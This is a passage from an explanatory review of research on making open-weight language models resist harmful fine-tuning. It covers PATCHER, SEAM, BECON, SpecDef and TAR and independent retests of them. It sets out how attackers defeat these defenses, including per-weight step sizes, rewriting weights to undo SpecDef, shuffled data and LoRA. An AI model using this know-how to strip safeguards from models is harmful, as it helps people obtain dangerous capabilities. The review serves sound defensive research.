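Neither Vaccine nor Booster, a method that rehearses a single step of harmful training, clearly improved on ordinary safety training here, and Vaccine did worse. The test partly put them at a disadvantage, since the researchers note that most earlier defenses were meant for lighter fine-tuning that changes the weights less. The figures for TAR need more caution. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers limited TAR to a training budget similar to that of the others, so 91.2% doesn't measure TAR at full strength.

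PATCHER's row shows that its protection depends heavily on which examples the attacker chooses. Its rehearsals used BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. When the attacker used other examples from the same collection, PATCHER cut the success rate by about two-thirds compared with ordinary safety training. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO, the success rate was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety training. The difference was larger on two other sets of test requests, but PATCHER still generalized poorly across domains.

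The size of the advantage also depends on who grades the answers. The researchers repeated the grading for the BeaverTails attack with four other models, and PATCHER came first with all of them. But averaged over three sets of test requests, its lead over ordinary safety training was a 59% reduction with Qwen3-Max and only 22% to 27% with the others, mainly because they marked far fewer of the ordinary model's answers as fully harmful. A student who checked a sample of the AdvBench answers by hand agreed with 42 of the 54 that Qwen3-Max had marked as harmful. The ranking therefore looks reliable, but the drop from 56.0% to 18.2% probably overstates the advantage.

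Larger models remained easier to corrupt. After the BeaverTails attack, the attack success rate on AdvBench with PATCHER was 33.1% for a model with 4 billion weights and 56.4% for one with 8 billion. With ordinary safety training, the rates were 56.2% and 90.7%. The models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. With TAR, the rate for the largest model was 80.8%, measured on the version that TAR's developers had released.

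The researchers also tested attackers who adapt to the defense. When attackers changed their training settings, the average success rate against PATCHER rose to 64.4% in the worst reported case, compared with 79.9% for ordinary safety training. With one different training goal, attacks succeeded slightly more often against PATCHER (42.1%) than against ordinary safety training (40.7%). The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses and suggest adding more varied attackers to the rehearsals. As a side effect, PATCHER helped against attacks that manipulate only the prompt and leave the weights alone, reducing the success rate of one automated attack from 53.5% to 15.0%.

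None of this shows that the attack takes much compute. The paper reports that ordinary safety training took one hour for 15,000 steps on the same small model. At that speed, the 2,000-step attack would take about eight minutes. PATCHER took 2.25 hours, far longer than the attacker would need. That imbalance is acceptable if one developer runs PATCHER once and thousands of attackers each have to run their own attack, but eight minutes of training is far from a prohibitive amount of compute.

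Running the attack for longer on the same 1,000 examples did not close the gap between PATCHER and the other defenses, whereas giving the attacker more examples gradually weakened PATCHER. An attacker might therefore need extra data more than extra computing. Data on general misbehavior is easy to find, since BeaverTails alone has more than 300,000 labeled question-and-answer pairs. For a specialized harm with few public examples, collecting enough data could be the main difficulty.

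### Harmful training that ruins the model

Wang and colleagues think that making attacks more expensive is too modest a goal. They think earlier defenses fail against stronger attacks because the models can still be trained on harmful data, so each training step still makes them more harmful. With their method, SEAM, they try to arrange the weights so that each such step also damages the model's general ability.

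SEAM does this by comparing two gradients, *g_a* from harmful examples and *g_b* from harmless ones. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to make this similarity as low as possible. If the gradients are opposite, a step that lowers the loss on harmful answers raises the loss on harmless ones, so the model loses its ability to answer anything as the attacker trains it.

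The full quantity that SEAM minimizes is

*L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd*

where *L_sd* is the similarity just described. The term *L_ul* pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps to get back to them and does more damage on the way. The term *L_up* trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it from falling apart during the treatment itself. When the researchers left out *L_up*, the model was close to random guessing before anyone attacked it. Calculating exactly how to lower *L_sd* would require the curvature of the loss in every pair of directions, which is far too much for a model with billions of weights, so SEAM estimates it from gradients at nearby points.

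The main tests used Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. The treatment did little damage to the model's other abilities. The treated model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the untreated model, and it learned new harmless tasks about as well. In one experiment, the researchers immunized the model with seven categories of harmful material and attacked it with the remaining categories at five strengths. The harmfulness scores are averages from an automatic classifier.

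| Attack strength | Harmfulness, untreated | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Under strong attacks, the untreated model became harmful and stayed capable. The SEAM model stopped giving harmful answers and then was no longer much use for anything, as its design intended. Its score of 26.6% is near random guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues report that a model ruined this way is extremely hard to repair.

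Elsewhere in the paper, a model counts as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its general ability is above 30%. None of the attacks in the main series met that standard, but the weakest attack in this experiment narrowly did, with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% general ability. The resulting model was much less harmful than the untreated model after the same attack. Still, the result suggests that there may be a range of attack strengths between those too weak to work and those strong enough to ruin the model.

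This is also why SEAM fits the economic view better than its paper suggests. An attacker who ruins a copy loses only the computing spent on it, because the original file is still there. SEAM also makes the attacker search for that gap. The search could be long if the gap is narrow or absent, but if the gap is easy to find, the collapse at higher strengths hardly matters.

A careful attacker would try to train the model on the harmful task while protecting its other abilities. Wang and colleagues tested a few such attacks and report that SEAM resisted them, but they say this kind of attack is the main one that still needs study. In a related test, they used a training set that was 20% harmful and otherwise harmless. The untreated model reached a harmfulness of 76.6%, while the SEAM model reached 9.5% and kept its general ability. They had not tested the method on very large models.

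### Harmful training that gets nowhere

A third approach is to make harmful training slow. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* introduces BECON, a method with this aim. The harmful loss is like a landscape. The weights are a position in it, lower ground means a more harmful model, and fine-tuning moves downhill by following the slope at its current position.

Two features of the loss surface can slow gradient descent. On a plateau the slope is nearly zero, so each step achieves little. In a long ravine with steep sides, steps have to be short to avoid bouncing from wall to wall, so progress along the gently sloping floor is slow. The condition number, *κ = σ_max/σ_min*, measures the second feature as the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest. A problem with a large *κ* is called badly conditioned.

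Earlier immunization research tried to make *κ* large. Nguyen, Le and their coauthors argue that this isn't enough, because a walker on steep ground can still descend quickly even if the ground is badly conditioned. They support this with a theorem about convergence speed, and design BECON to produce both features. It minimizes

*L_align + λ₁·L_plateau + λ₂·L_min − λ₃·L_max*

where the *λ*s are fixed weights that set the balance. In each round, the developer does the following:

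1. Train on harmful requests with safe answers, as in ordinary safety training. This is *L_align*.
2. Simulate one small step of harmful training and measure how far the harmful loss falls. The fall is *L_plateau*, and making it smaller flattens the ground. Examples that react most to the step count most.
3. Split the harmful examples into small groups and calculate a gradient for each. The squared lengths of the shortest and longest gradients, *L_min* and *L_max*, serve as cheap substitutes for the weakest and strongest curvature. Making the first smaller and the second larger pushes *κ* up.

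The flattening term, which the paper acknowledges closely resembles Booster, accounts for most of the reduction in harmful answers. In a test with Llama-2-7B, 20% of a customer's 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems. With ordinary safety training alone, an automatic moderator flagged 23.94% of the model's answers to harmful requests. Adding only the curvature terms lowered this to 20.13%, and adding only the flattening term lowered it to 10.40%. The full method, which combines both, lowered it to 3.72%.

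That test imitates a fine-tuning service. For an attacker who holds the weights, the researchers trained the same model on harmful examples only and varied the number of passes through them. These are the shares of answers that the moderator flagged:

| Defense | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63% | 50.64% | 54.51% | 55.08% | 54.94% |
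| RepNoise | 13.02% | 16.31% | 15.74% | 43.35% | 55.79% |
| Vaccine | 1.57% | 8.30% | 30.04% | 55.08% | 59.37% |
| Booster | 1.43% | 2.58% | 24.32% | 48.78% | 51.93% |
| BECON | 1.00% | 3.43% | 27.47% | 50.21% | 52.50% |

RepNoise is meant to turn the model's internal signals for harmful material into noise. All five defenses end up between 52% and 59% and differ mainly in how long they take to get there, so they offer only weak resistance. If a defender set *φ* at 5%, BECON would hold for 10 passes and fail by 20.

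Raising the number of training passes an attack needs from 5 to 50 isn't much of a financial obstacle. It multiplies the computing by ten, but an attacker who can afford 5 passes through a modest set of examples can generally afford 50. To make the attack unaffordable for them, a defense would have to multiply the number of passes needed by thousands.

The table also doesn't support a firm ranking of the methods. Booster did slightly better than BECON in every column except the first, but BECON did better in most tests that varied the size of the attacker's steps. Each figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated the 20-pass test twice, BECON's results stayed close to 25%, but RepNoise's were 44.35% and 36.91%, far above the 15.74% in the table. A defender relying on the table's figure would have badly overestimated RepNoise's protection.

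BECON did better at stopping models from relearning material after unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. After unlearning, a 7-billion-weight model correctly answered 26% of a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, about what guessing would give. Three passes of retraining on the forgotten material brought its score back to 51%, but with BECON added the score stayed at 26%. In a separate test with 60 retraining examples, the scores were 63% without BECON and 36% with it. These attacks were also short, but the results suggest that it may be harder for an attacker to make a model relearn something than to make it stop refusing.

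The researchers don't claim a general guarantee. They expect less protection when the attacker's harmful material differs greatly from the examples used for immunization, although BECON did well in a smaller test with harmful examples from another collection. Immunization also reduces the model's performance for honest users. Llama-2-7B's score on a test of school science questions fell from 76.30% to 71.74%, and after fine-tuning on mathematics problems it solved 15.97% of the test problems instead of 18.17%.

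## Whether a defense fixed at release can guarantee that expense

A test shows how much effort a defense demanded of the attackers who took part, but a guarantee would also have to cover attackers who didn't. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines such a guarantee as a minimum number of training steps, calculated from the released model, that every attack in a stated family would need. The smallest family contains one attack, with fixed data, training method and settings. A larger one might include other training methods, or let the attacker rewrite the weights before training starts.

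A guarantee that covers only a small family of training methods can be useless against others, because a loss that one method reduces very slowly may be easy for another to reduce.

### A loss that is slow for one method and fast for another

Suppose a model has only two weights, *x* and *y*, and the attacker wants to minimize this harmful loss:

*L(x, y) = ½(x² + y²/10,000)*

The loss is lowest when both weights, *x* and *y*, are 0, and the attacker starts with both at 1. At each step, gradient descent, the standard training method, subtracts from each weight the step size times the slope in that weight's direction. The slope is *x* in the first direction and *y*/10,000 in the second. With a step size of 1, *x* reaches 0 in the first step, but *y* loses only a ten-thousandth of its value at each step and takes about 46,050 steps to fall to 0.01.

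Larger steps don't help much. Each step multiplies *x* by 1 minus the step size, so training diverges at any step size above 2. With a step size of 3, for example, *x* goes from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8. The best single step size is just under 2, and it still needs about 23,000 steps.

The attacker can instead use a different step size for each weight, 1 for *x* and 10,000 for *y*. Both weights then reach 0 in a single step. The attacker has changed only the training method, not the loss or the starting point.

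Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Here it is 1 in the *x* direction and 1/10,000 in the *y* direction, so the condition number, the ratio of the two, is 10,000. Plain gradient descent can need a number of steps roughly proportional to the condition number, but an attacker who starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 finishes in one step.

The attacker can also speed up this attack by storing *z* = *y*/100 in the file instead of *y*. The model computes exactly what it did before, but the loss becomes ½(*x*² + *z*²), which has a condition number of 1, and plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that if an invertible matrix *A* rewrites the weights without changing the loss, gradient descent on the rewritten weights behaves like gradient descent on the old ones with every gradient multiplied by *A*⁻¹*A*⁻ᵀ. In the example,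 this multiplies the step for *y* by 10,000, which is the same as choosing a separate step size for it.

The effect also appears in real networks. The researchers made a very small language model unlearn a task and then rewrote its weights without changing its outputs. Relearning the task took 280 steps without the rewrite and 25 with it, in a single pair of runs.

A developer can use the same freedom in the other direction and release a model in a form that is slow to train.

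### How SpecDef slows training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a defense on this idea and then worked out what it would take to undo it. Rosati also led the earlier *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, and the new paper supplies some of the theory that framework lacked.

They start with standard results on how many steps training needs. Let *C* be the largest curvature that training can meet, *d* the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants, and *ε* the accuracy the attacker requires. For plain gradient descent, the number of steps that is sure to be enough is

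*(C·d)²/ε²*

and for Nesterov's accelerated method, on losses shaped like a simple bowl, it is

*√(2C·d²/ε) − 1*

The two formulas measure accuracy differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but both grow with *C*. If *C* rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the first grows 10,000-fold and the second about tenfold. No method that uses only slopes can improve on Nesterov's rate in general.

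These formulas give a number of steps that always suffices, so they don't prove that an attack will be slow. A lucky attacker, like the one who starts at *y* = 0, may need far fewer. High curvature limits the step size more reliably than it slows the attack. The best step size is about 1/*C*, and training can diverge above 2/*C*, as it did above 2 in the example.

Rosati and colleagues are left with raising the curvature because they find the other ways they consider to slow an attacker unpromising. A developer could try to trap training in a valley where the harmful loss is still high, but such valleys seem to be rare in large networks, finding them is computationally intractable, and training with some added noise can escape them. Moving the weights far from the ones the attacker wants has worked badly, because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. Making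 the gradients noisy failed as a defense in other areas of machine learning.

A model with billions of weights has far too many curvatures to calculate, so the researchers prove a bound that depends on individual weight matrices. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. If *B* is one of the model's weight matrices, and *A* and *C′* stand for the parts of the calculation on either side of it, then

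*largest curvature ≥ σ(A)·σ₁(B)·σ(C′)·cos θ₁·cos θ₂*

where *σ₁(B)* is the largest singular value of *B*, and *σ(A)* and *σ(C′)* are singular values of the other two parts. The cosines measure how well the directions that the three parts stretch line up. Doubling *σ₁(B)* doubles the bound, unless the directions fail to line up at all, in which case the bound is zero and tells the developer nothing. Treating several matrices, and several singular values in each, makes that less likely.

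Their method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a number *α* and adds other matrices that cancel the effect on the model's output. A model with two weights shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, both equal to 1. Changing *a* to 100 and *b* to 0.01 leaves every output the same. But adding 0.01 to *b*, which used to raise the output by 1%, now doubles it. A training step size that suited the old weights is now far too large.

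The attacker can respond with smaller steps, but computers store weights with limited precision, so very small changes have no effect. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models stop learning when the step size falls below about one millionth. If *α* is large enough, even the smallest step size that still changes the weights wrecks the model, so no step size works.

SpecDef takes very little work for the developer, who doesn't need to collect harmful examples or rehearse attacks. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds, while PATCHER took 2.25 hours on a model less than a tenth of the size. The treated language model's scores on four general tests each changed by at most one point, even with *α* at one billion.

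### SpecDef against attackers who don't adapt

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The researchers applied SpecDef to the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, tried five step sizes for the attack, and repeated each attack three times. A run ended when the model scored above 60% on the attacker's task or diverged, which they defined as its perplexity doubling. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Like Henderson and colleagues, they count a ruined model as a success for the defense.

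In one set of tests, the attacker retrained a model that had unlearned material related to biological weapons. Without SpecDef, the model scored above 60% on a multiple-choice test after about 26 to 120 steps, depending on the step size. With SpecDef and *α* at 10,000, every run diverged, on average within about 13 steps, and accuracy stayed near 20%, slightly worse than guessing.

The other attack trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The table shows the results for the smallest step size.

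| Multiplier *α* | Average steps until the run ended | Average harmfulness score at the end | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | 293 | 0.62 | None |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.67 | Some |
| 2,500 | 20 | 0.65 | Some |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.62 | Some |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.04 | All |

With the multiplier *α* at 1,000, the model became harmful in about a ninth of the steps it had needed without any defense, although at least one of the three runs also damaged its general ability. Rosati and colleagues expected this speedup because SpecDef makes the slopes steeper, so any step that doesn't overshoot achieves more. They intend the method only for multipliers large enough to make training diverge. The same *α* of 10,000 that stopped the relearning attack did not reliably stop this one, so a developer has to find the right value by testing, and a value that is too low makes the model easier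 to attack than it would be with no defense.

A test on gpt-oss-20b produced the same pattern. Training an undefended copy to the target score took 193 to 580 steps. With *α* at 1,000 and the smallest step size, training took about 16 steps, and some runs again diverged. With *α* at 10,000, all runs diverged.

SpecDef also worked on image models. The researchers took a version of Stable Diffusion from which an earlier method had erased nudity and fine-tuned it to bring the nudity back. They counted an average of 311 instances of nudity across 205 images with no further protection, 128 with Zheng and Yeh's IMMA, and none with SpecDef. A count of zero doesn't show that the images were any good, since a model that produced only noise would also score zero.

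In the two-weight example, an attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a suitable step size for each weight. Several practical training methods try to do something similar by estimating the curvature during training. The researchers tested three of them, Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Sophia failed at an *α* of 1,000 and AdaHessian at 10,000. Muon did best, and at 1,000 it was sometimes faster than on the undefended model, but at 100,000 all its runs diverged. The two-weight example is easy because the exact curvature is known, but these methods have only rough estimates of it, and it changes as the weights move.

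SpecDef's main drawback is that it blocks all fine-tuning, whether the data is harmful or not. It therefore fails the trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. A company that tries to train the model on questions about parcels will not accidentally remove the safeguards, but only because the training will fail. If the company still wants a parcel assistant, it will have to choose another model or undo the defense.

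### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef isn't hard to undo for someone who recognizes it. They had found an attack that works on the whole class of methods SpecDef belongs to, so they didn't try to disguise its changes. This class, which they call spectral reparameterization, includes any method that can raise a model's largest curvature above any level the developer chooses while keeping the outputs the same, or nearly so.

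Their first limiting theorem identifies where such a defense has to be. It makes these assumptions:

- The model is a feed-forward network, which passes its input through a series of layers.
- The inputs have a maximum size.
- The activation functions, which are simple functions applied between the layers, don't greatly magnify differences in their inputs. The same is true of their first two derivatives, where these exist.

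Under these assumptions, a method can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. This is because the curvature is computed from the data, the activation functions and the weight matrices, and the assumptions bound the contribution of the first two. With some further technical conditions, the researchers extend the result to the components of modern language models.

The second theorem bounds how many layers an attacker must add to undo the defense. Let *M* be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model, which measures the defense's strength. For any whole number *k*, an attacker can reduce *M* to *M*^(1/*k*) without changing what the model does, and the resulting model has at most *k* times as many layers. If *M* is 10⁶, then *k* = 2 reduces it to 10³ and *k* = 3 reduces it to 10².

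This favors the attacker. Suppose that training works again once the strength is down to 100. With *M* at 10⁶, the attacker needs *k* = 3. Raising *M* a millionfold, to 10¹², only doubles the required *k* to 6, because *k* grows with the logarithm of *M*. The defender also can't raise *M* forever, since computers can represent only a limited range of numbers.

The researchers tested the theorem on Llama-3.1-8B with SpecDef on a single layer. For each *k*, the table shows the strength that should remain if the multiplier *α* is treated as *M*, and whether the model could relearn the material on biological weapons.

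| *k* | *α* = 10⁵ | *α* = 10⁶ | *α* = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not undone) | 100,000: diverged | 1,000,000: diverged | 1,000,000,000: diverged |
| 2 | 316: relearned in 130 steps | 1,000: diverged | 31,623: diverged |
| 3 | 46: relearned in 80 steps | 100: relearned in 100 steps | 1,000: diverged |
| 4 | 18: relearned in 30 steps | 32: relearned in 30 steps | 178: relearned in 30 steps |

The results fit the theorem closely. Training worked whenever the remaining strength was 316 or less and diverged whenever it was 1,000 or more. At *k* = 4, even a multiplier of one billion gave no visible protection.

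Undoing SpecDef is harder when it covers the whole model, because moderate stretching multiplies across many layers. The researchers tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small open-weight model with 360 million weights, which SpecDef had enlarged to 876 million. They report that the attacker had to make the defended model about 4 times larger with *α* at 10⁵, 6 times larger at 10⁶ and 10 times larger at 10⁷. At 10⁷ the model ended up with 4.99 billion weights. That is nearly 14 times the original 360 million but only 5.7 times 876 million, so the figure of 10 probably leaves out some parts of the model.

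Even the largest of these increases was small in absolute terms. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and the average time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Without SpecDef, ten training steps were enough to remove this model's safeguards. If the attacker again needed ten steps after undoing the defense, the training would take 75 seconds instead of 27.

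The expense would be greater for a larger model. Storing 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, storing 80 billion would take 160, and training needs more memory than storage alone. Rosati and colleagues treated only one layer of Llama-3.1-8B because they lacked the computing power for more. An attack that strains a university laboratory's budget would stop many amateurs, but a company or a government could easily afford it.

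The theorems of Rosati and colleagues cover only defenses that raise curvature without limit and leave the outputs alone. The researchers conclude more broadly that the attack works on any defense that tries to maximize the time harmful training takes. That conclusion also depends on their case against trapping the attacker in a bad valley, moving the weights away and making the gradients noisy. Because this case rests on earlier research and general reasoning, it gives good reason to expect such defenses to fail but doesn't rule out exceptions.

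Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reach a related limit with a different argument. If a developer calculates a guarantee from a property that stays the same when an attacker rewrites the weights, such as the model's outputs, the guarantee must be the same for every rewritten version. It therefore can't exceed the number of steps needed to retrain the fastest version. They apply this to the amount of harmful information left in a model, and show that removing all of it does not by itself guarantee slow retraining.

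### Whether flat regions help

The theorems that establish limits on these defenses apply to those that make the loss steeper. BECON, the method Nguyen and colleagues present in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, relies mostly on making the loss flatter. Rosati and colleagues doubt that simple flattening can work, because lower curvature lets the attacker take larger steps without training diverging. They add that defenses that flatten the loss are even easier to defeat than those that make it steeper.

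The attacker who starts at *y* = 0 illustrates why Nguyen and colleagues don't rely on a large condition number alone. Their theorem gives a minimum for the harmful loss left to remove after a given number of steps. This minimum is higher when the condition number is large and when the gradients along the way are small.

The theorem assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, with a step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature. Language models don't meet the first assumption, and attackers usually train on small batches of examples, which the researchers leave to future work.

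The two-weight example resolves much of the disagreement. If *x* is removed, the loss is only *y*²/20,000, and its slope at the start is 0.0001. Training with a step size of 1 then takes 46,050 steps, but the attacker can choose a step size of 10,000 and finish in one. Rosati and colleagues are therefore right that flatness alone is a poor defense against someone who chooses the step size. With *x* restored, any single step size above 2 makes training diverge, so the flat direction does slow the attacker down. Flatness in one direction helps when the loss is steep in another, and BECON is designed to create this combination. An attacker who can set separate step sizes for different weights, or rewrite the weights, can still get around it.

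BECON's results support the worry about larger steps. A moderator flagged 1.00% of the model's answers as harmful when the attacker used a step size of 0.00001, 34.33% at five times that step size, and 47.93% at ten times. Nguyen and colleagues say their theorem predicts this weakness.

In a fine-tuning service, the developer sets or at least limits the step size, so a customer can't just take bigger steps to cross a flat region. Flattening accounted for most of BECON's benefit in a simulated service of this kind. Whether flat regions help therefore depends largely on who controls the training settings, and the two teams mostly assumed different people controlled them.

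The two groups also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Rosati and colleagues accept that a subtler kind of flattening, aimed at particular directions, might provide some resistance. Nguyen and colleagues cite the limits on purely curvature-based defenses and consider them consistent with their own analysis.

### What the theorems leave open

A defense that doesn't depend on slow training falls outside the theorems. Wang and colleagues' SEAM may be an example, since it is designed so that harmful training proceeds but ruins the model. The theorems don't show that SEAM works, and an attacker might still find a way to rewrite the model's weights, but proving that SEAM fails would need a different argument.

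*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defense that blocks harmful requests by comparing a measurement of the model's internal signals with a threshold. The developer sets the threshold at release, using a reference collection of harmful requests. In the main experiments, harmful fine-tuning did not raise the attack success rate in any of six combinations of model and dataset. However, the threshold stayed fixed during fine-tuning and testing. A fine-tuning service can keep it fixed, but someone who has downloaded the model can change the threshold or remove the check.

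Rosati and colleagues suggest looking outside the weights for security guarantees. They suggest hardware attestation, in which a chip verifies that it is running approved software, and functional encryption, which lets a user obtain the result of a particular calculation without seeing everything that went into it. They also mention compiling models, which could mean distributing them in a form that runs but is hard to modify. All of these would take away some of the attacker's control over the model, so a model protected this way would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. The researchers offer them as research directions and don't test them.

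The theorems also have little bearing on attackers who lack skill or money. The attack on SpecDef requires someone to recognize the defense, understand the mathematics and have enough computer memory for a much larger model. Rosati and colleagues accept that these requirements could deter people with few resources, but not a state that wants help with a weapon. If somebody published a program that carries out the attack, attackers would no longer need the skill, but anyone running the training themselves would still need the memory.

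Finally, a guarantee could cover training on particular data instead of all training. In the two-weight example, suppose harmless tasks depend only on *x* and harmful ones only on *y*. Ordinary users could then train the model in one step, while an attacker using plain gradient descent would need tens of thousands of steps. A defense like this would remove SpecDef's main drawback, and Rosati and colleagues proposed it as future work. In July 2026, a team with many of the same members pursued the idea in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. A developer can calculate a finite-sample guarantee from a limited number of examples. According to Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, the convergence guarantees in this line of work hold "under specified attack assumptions".

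Those assumptions may not hold. Harmful and harmless tasks may not separate as neatly as *x* and *y*, since a model uses much of the same knowledge to explain chemistry to a student as to a poisoner. An attacker may also bring data unlike anything the developer had in mind, which is why PATCHER was weak against examples from Toxic-DPO. A proof about one source of harmful data would not cover another. The theorem about the effort needed to undo a defense also doesn't depend on the attacker's data, so if a data-specific defense works by enlarging singular values, an informed attacker could presumably shrink them again with similar effort.

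## How immunized models fare when testers choose the training

Without a guarantee that covers every attack, the evidence for a defense comes from tests. The team that builds the defense usually also chooses the attacks, and adjusts its method until the defense withstands them. The published result can be accurate and still poorly predict how the defense will handle an attack that differs in a detail the team didn't think to vary.

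### The retest of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how small such a detail can be. They chose to retest RepNoise and TAR because the developers of both had clearly stated what kind of attacker they had in mind and what would count as failure. They used the protected models the developers had released and mostly kept to attacks these models were said to withstand.

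RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their program presented the examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues kept the program, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The original results fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the step sizes, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defense.

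The TAR model had unlearned material related to biological weapons and answered about 25% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, no better than guessing. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times with different random choices, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score before unlearning, so a single failed run of an attack is weak evidence that a defense works.

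Both defenses also did worse when the testers replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used one. A minor change to the training schedule made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that much of TAR's resistance came from training becoming unstable in the first few steps. That would explain why the results varied so much from run to run, and why steadier training defeated it.

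Averaging results can also hide a failure. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the mean in their main results. Twenty of the attacks were variations of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Only two used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The developers themselves had found that LoRA largely broke the defense. Suppose the two LoRA attacks bring a model back to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 25%. The average is 28%, which looks like success even though any attacker who tries LoRA can get past the defense.

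*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, limited its claim to the attacks it tested, though the limit is easy to overlook. It describes TAR as the first method robust under "the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

The choice of test questions and their format mattered as well. When Qi and colleagues put the questions to TAR's first released version in the model's usual chat format and read its full written answers, it scored above 45% without any further training. The developers had meanwhile found that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained many biology texts. They removed these and released a second version, which passed the same check. Both versions had serious side effects:

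| Test | No defense | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

A developer who checked only general knowledge would have seen a drop of about ten points and missed the near-total loss of mathematical ability. The second version often produced nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions. Both versions also answered other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original model did, so immunizing the model against one danger had weakened its ordinary safety training.

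Finally, Qi and colleagues trained immunized models on harmless material. About 100 harmless examples largely restored RepNoise's harmful answers, and training TAR only on the texts it was supposed to remember restored much of its score on biological weapons. The training material didn't contain the knowledge the models regained, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Qi and colleagues would like developers to state the limits of a defense as exactly as safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a model would have to specify the attacker's data, training methods, number of training steps and number of attempts.

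### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Two defenses are a small sample, and results for the others were hard to compare because each team used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate harmless fine-tuning, six train the model on harmful material in different ways, and one disturbs the model's internal signals while it answers, without changing its weights.

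An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model and kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, and the researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search would have overstated the danger, because a badly damaged model may agree to any request but can't give much help. In one case, tampering lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

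All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the developers of different defenses. One of these defenses, TAR, lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Since the 10% limit applies to the model as released, an attack on TAR could count as successful even if the attacked model was far less capable than the original Llama.

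Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defenses using their inventors' default settings and applied each to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven, including Booster, left the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Targeted Vaccine and another method, CTRL, severely damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and their average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. TAR helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two.

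A rebuilt defense can do worse than the original if the default settings don't suit the new model, so these results are less conclusive than those for the five released versions. The main experiments also cover only models with up to 8 billion weights. In a smaller test without defenses, a model with 32 billion weights and one with 70 billion were about as easy to corrupt as smaller models from the same families.

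### Ten defenses at five step sizes

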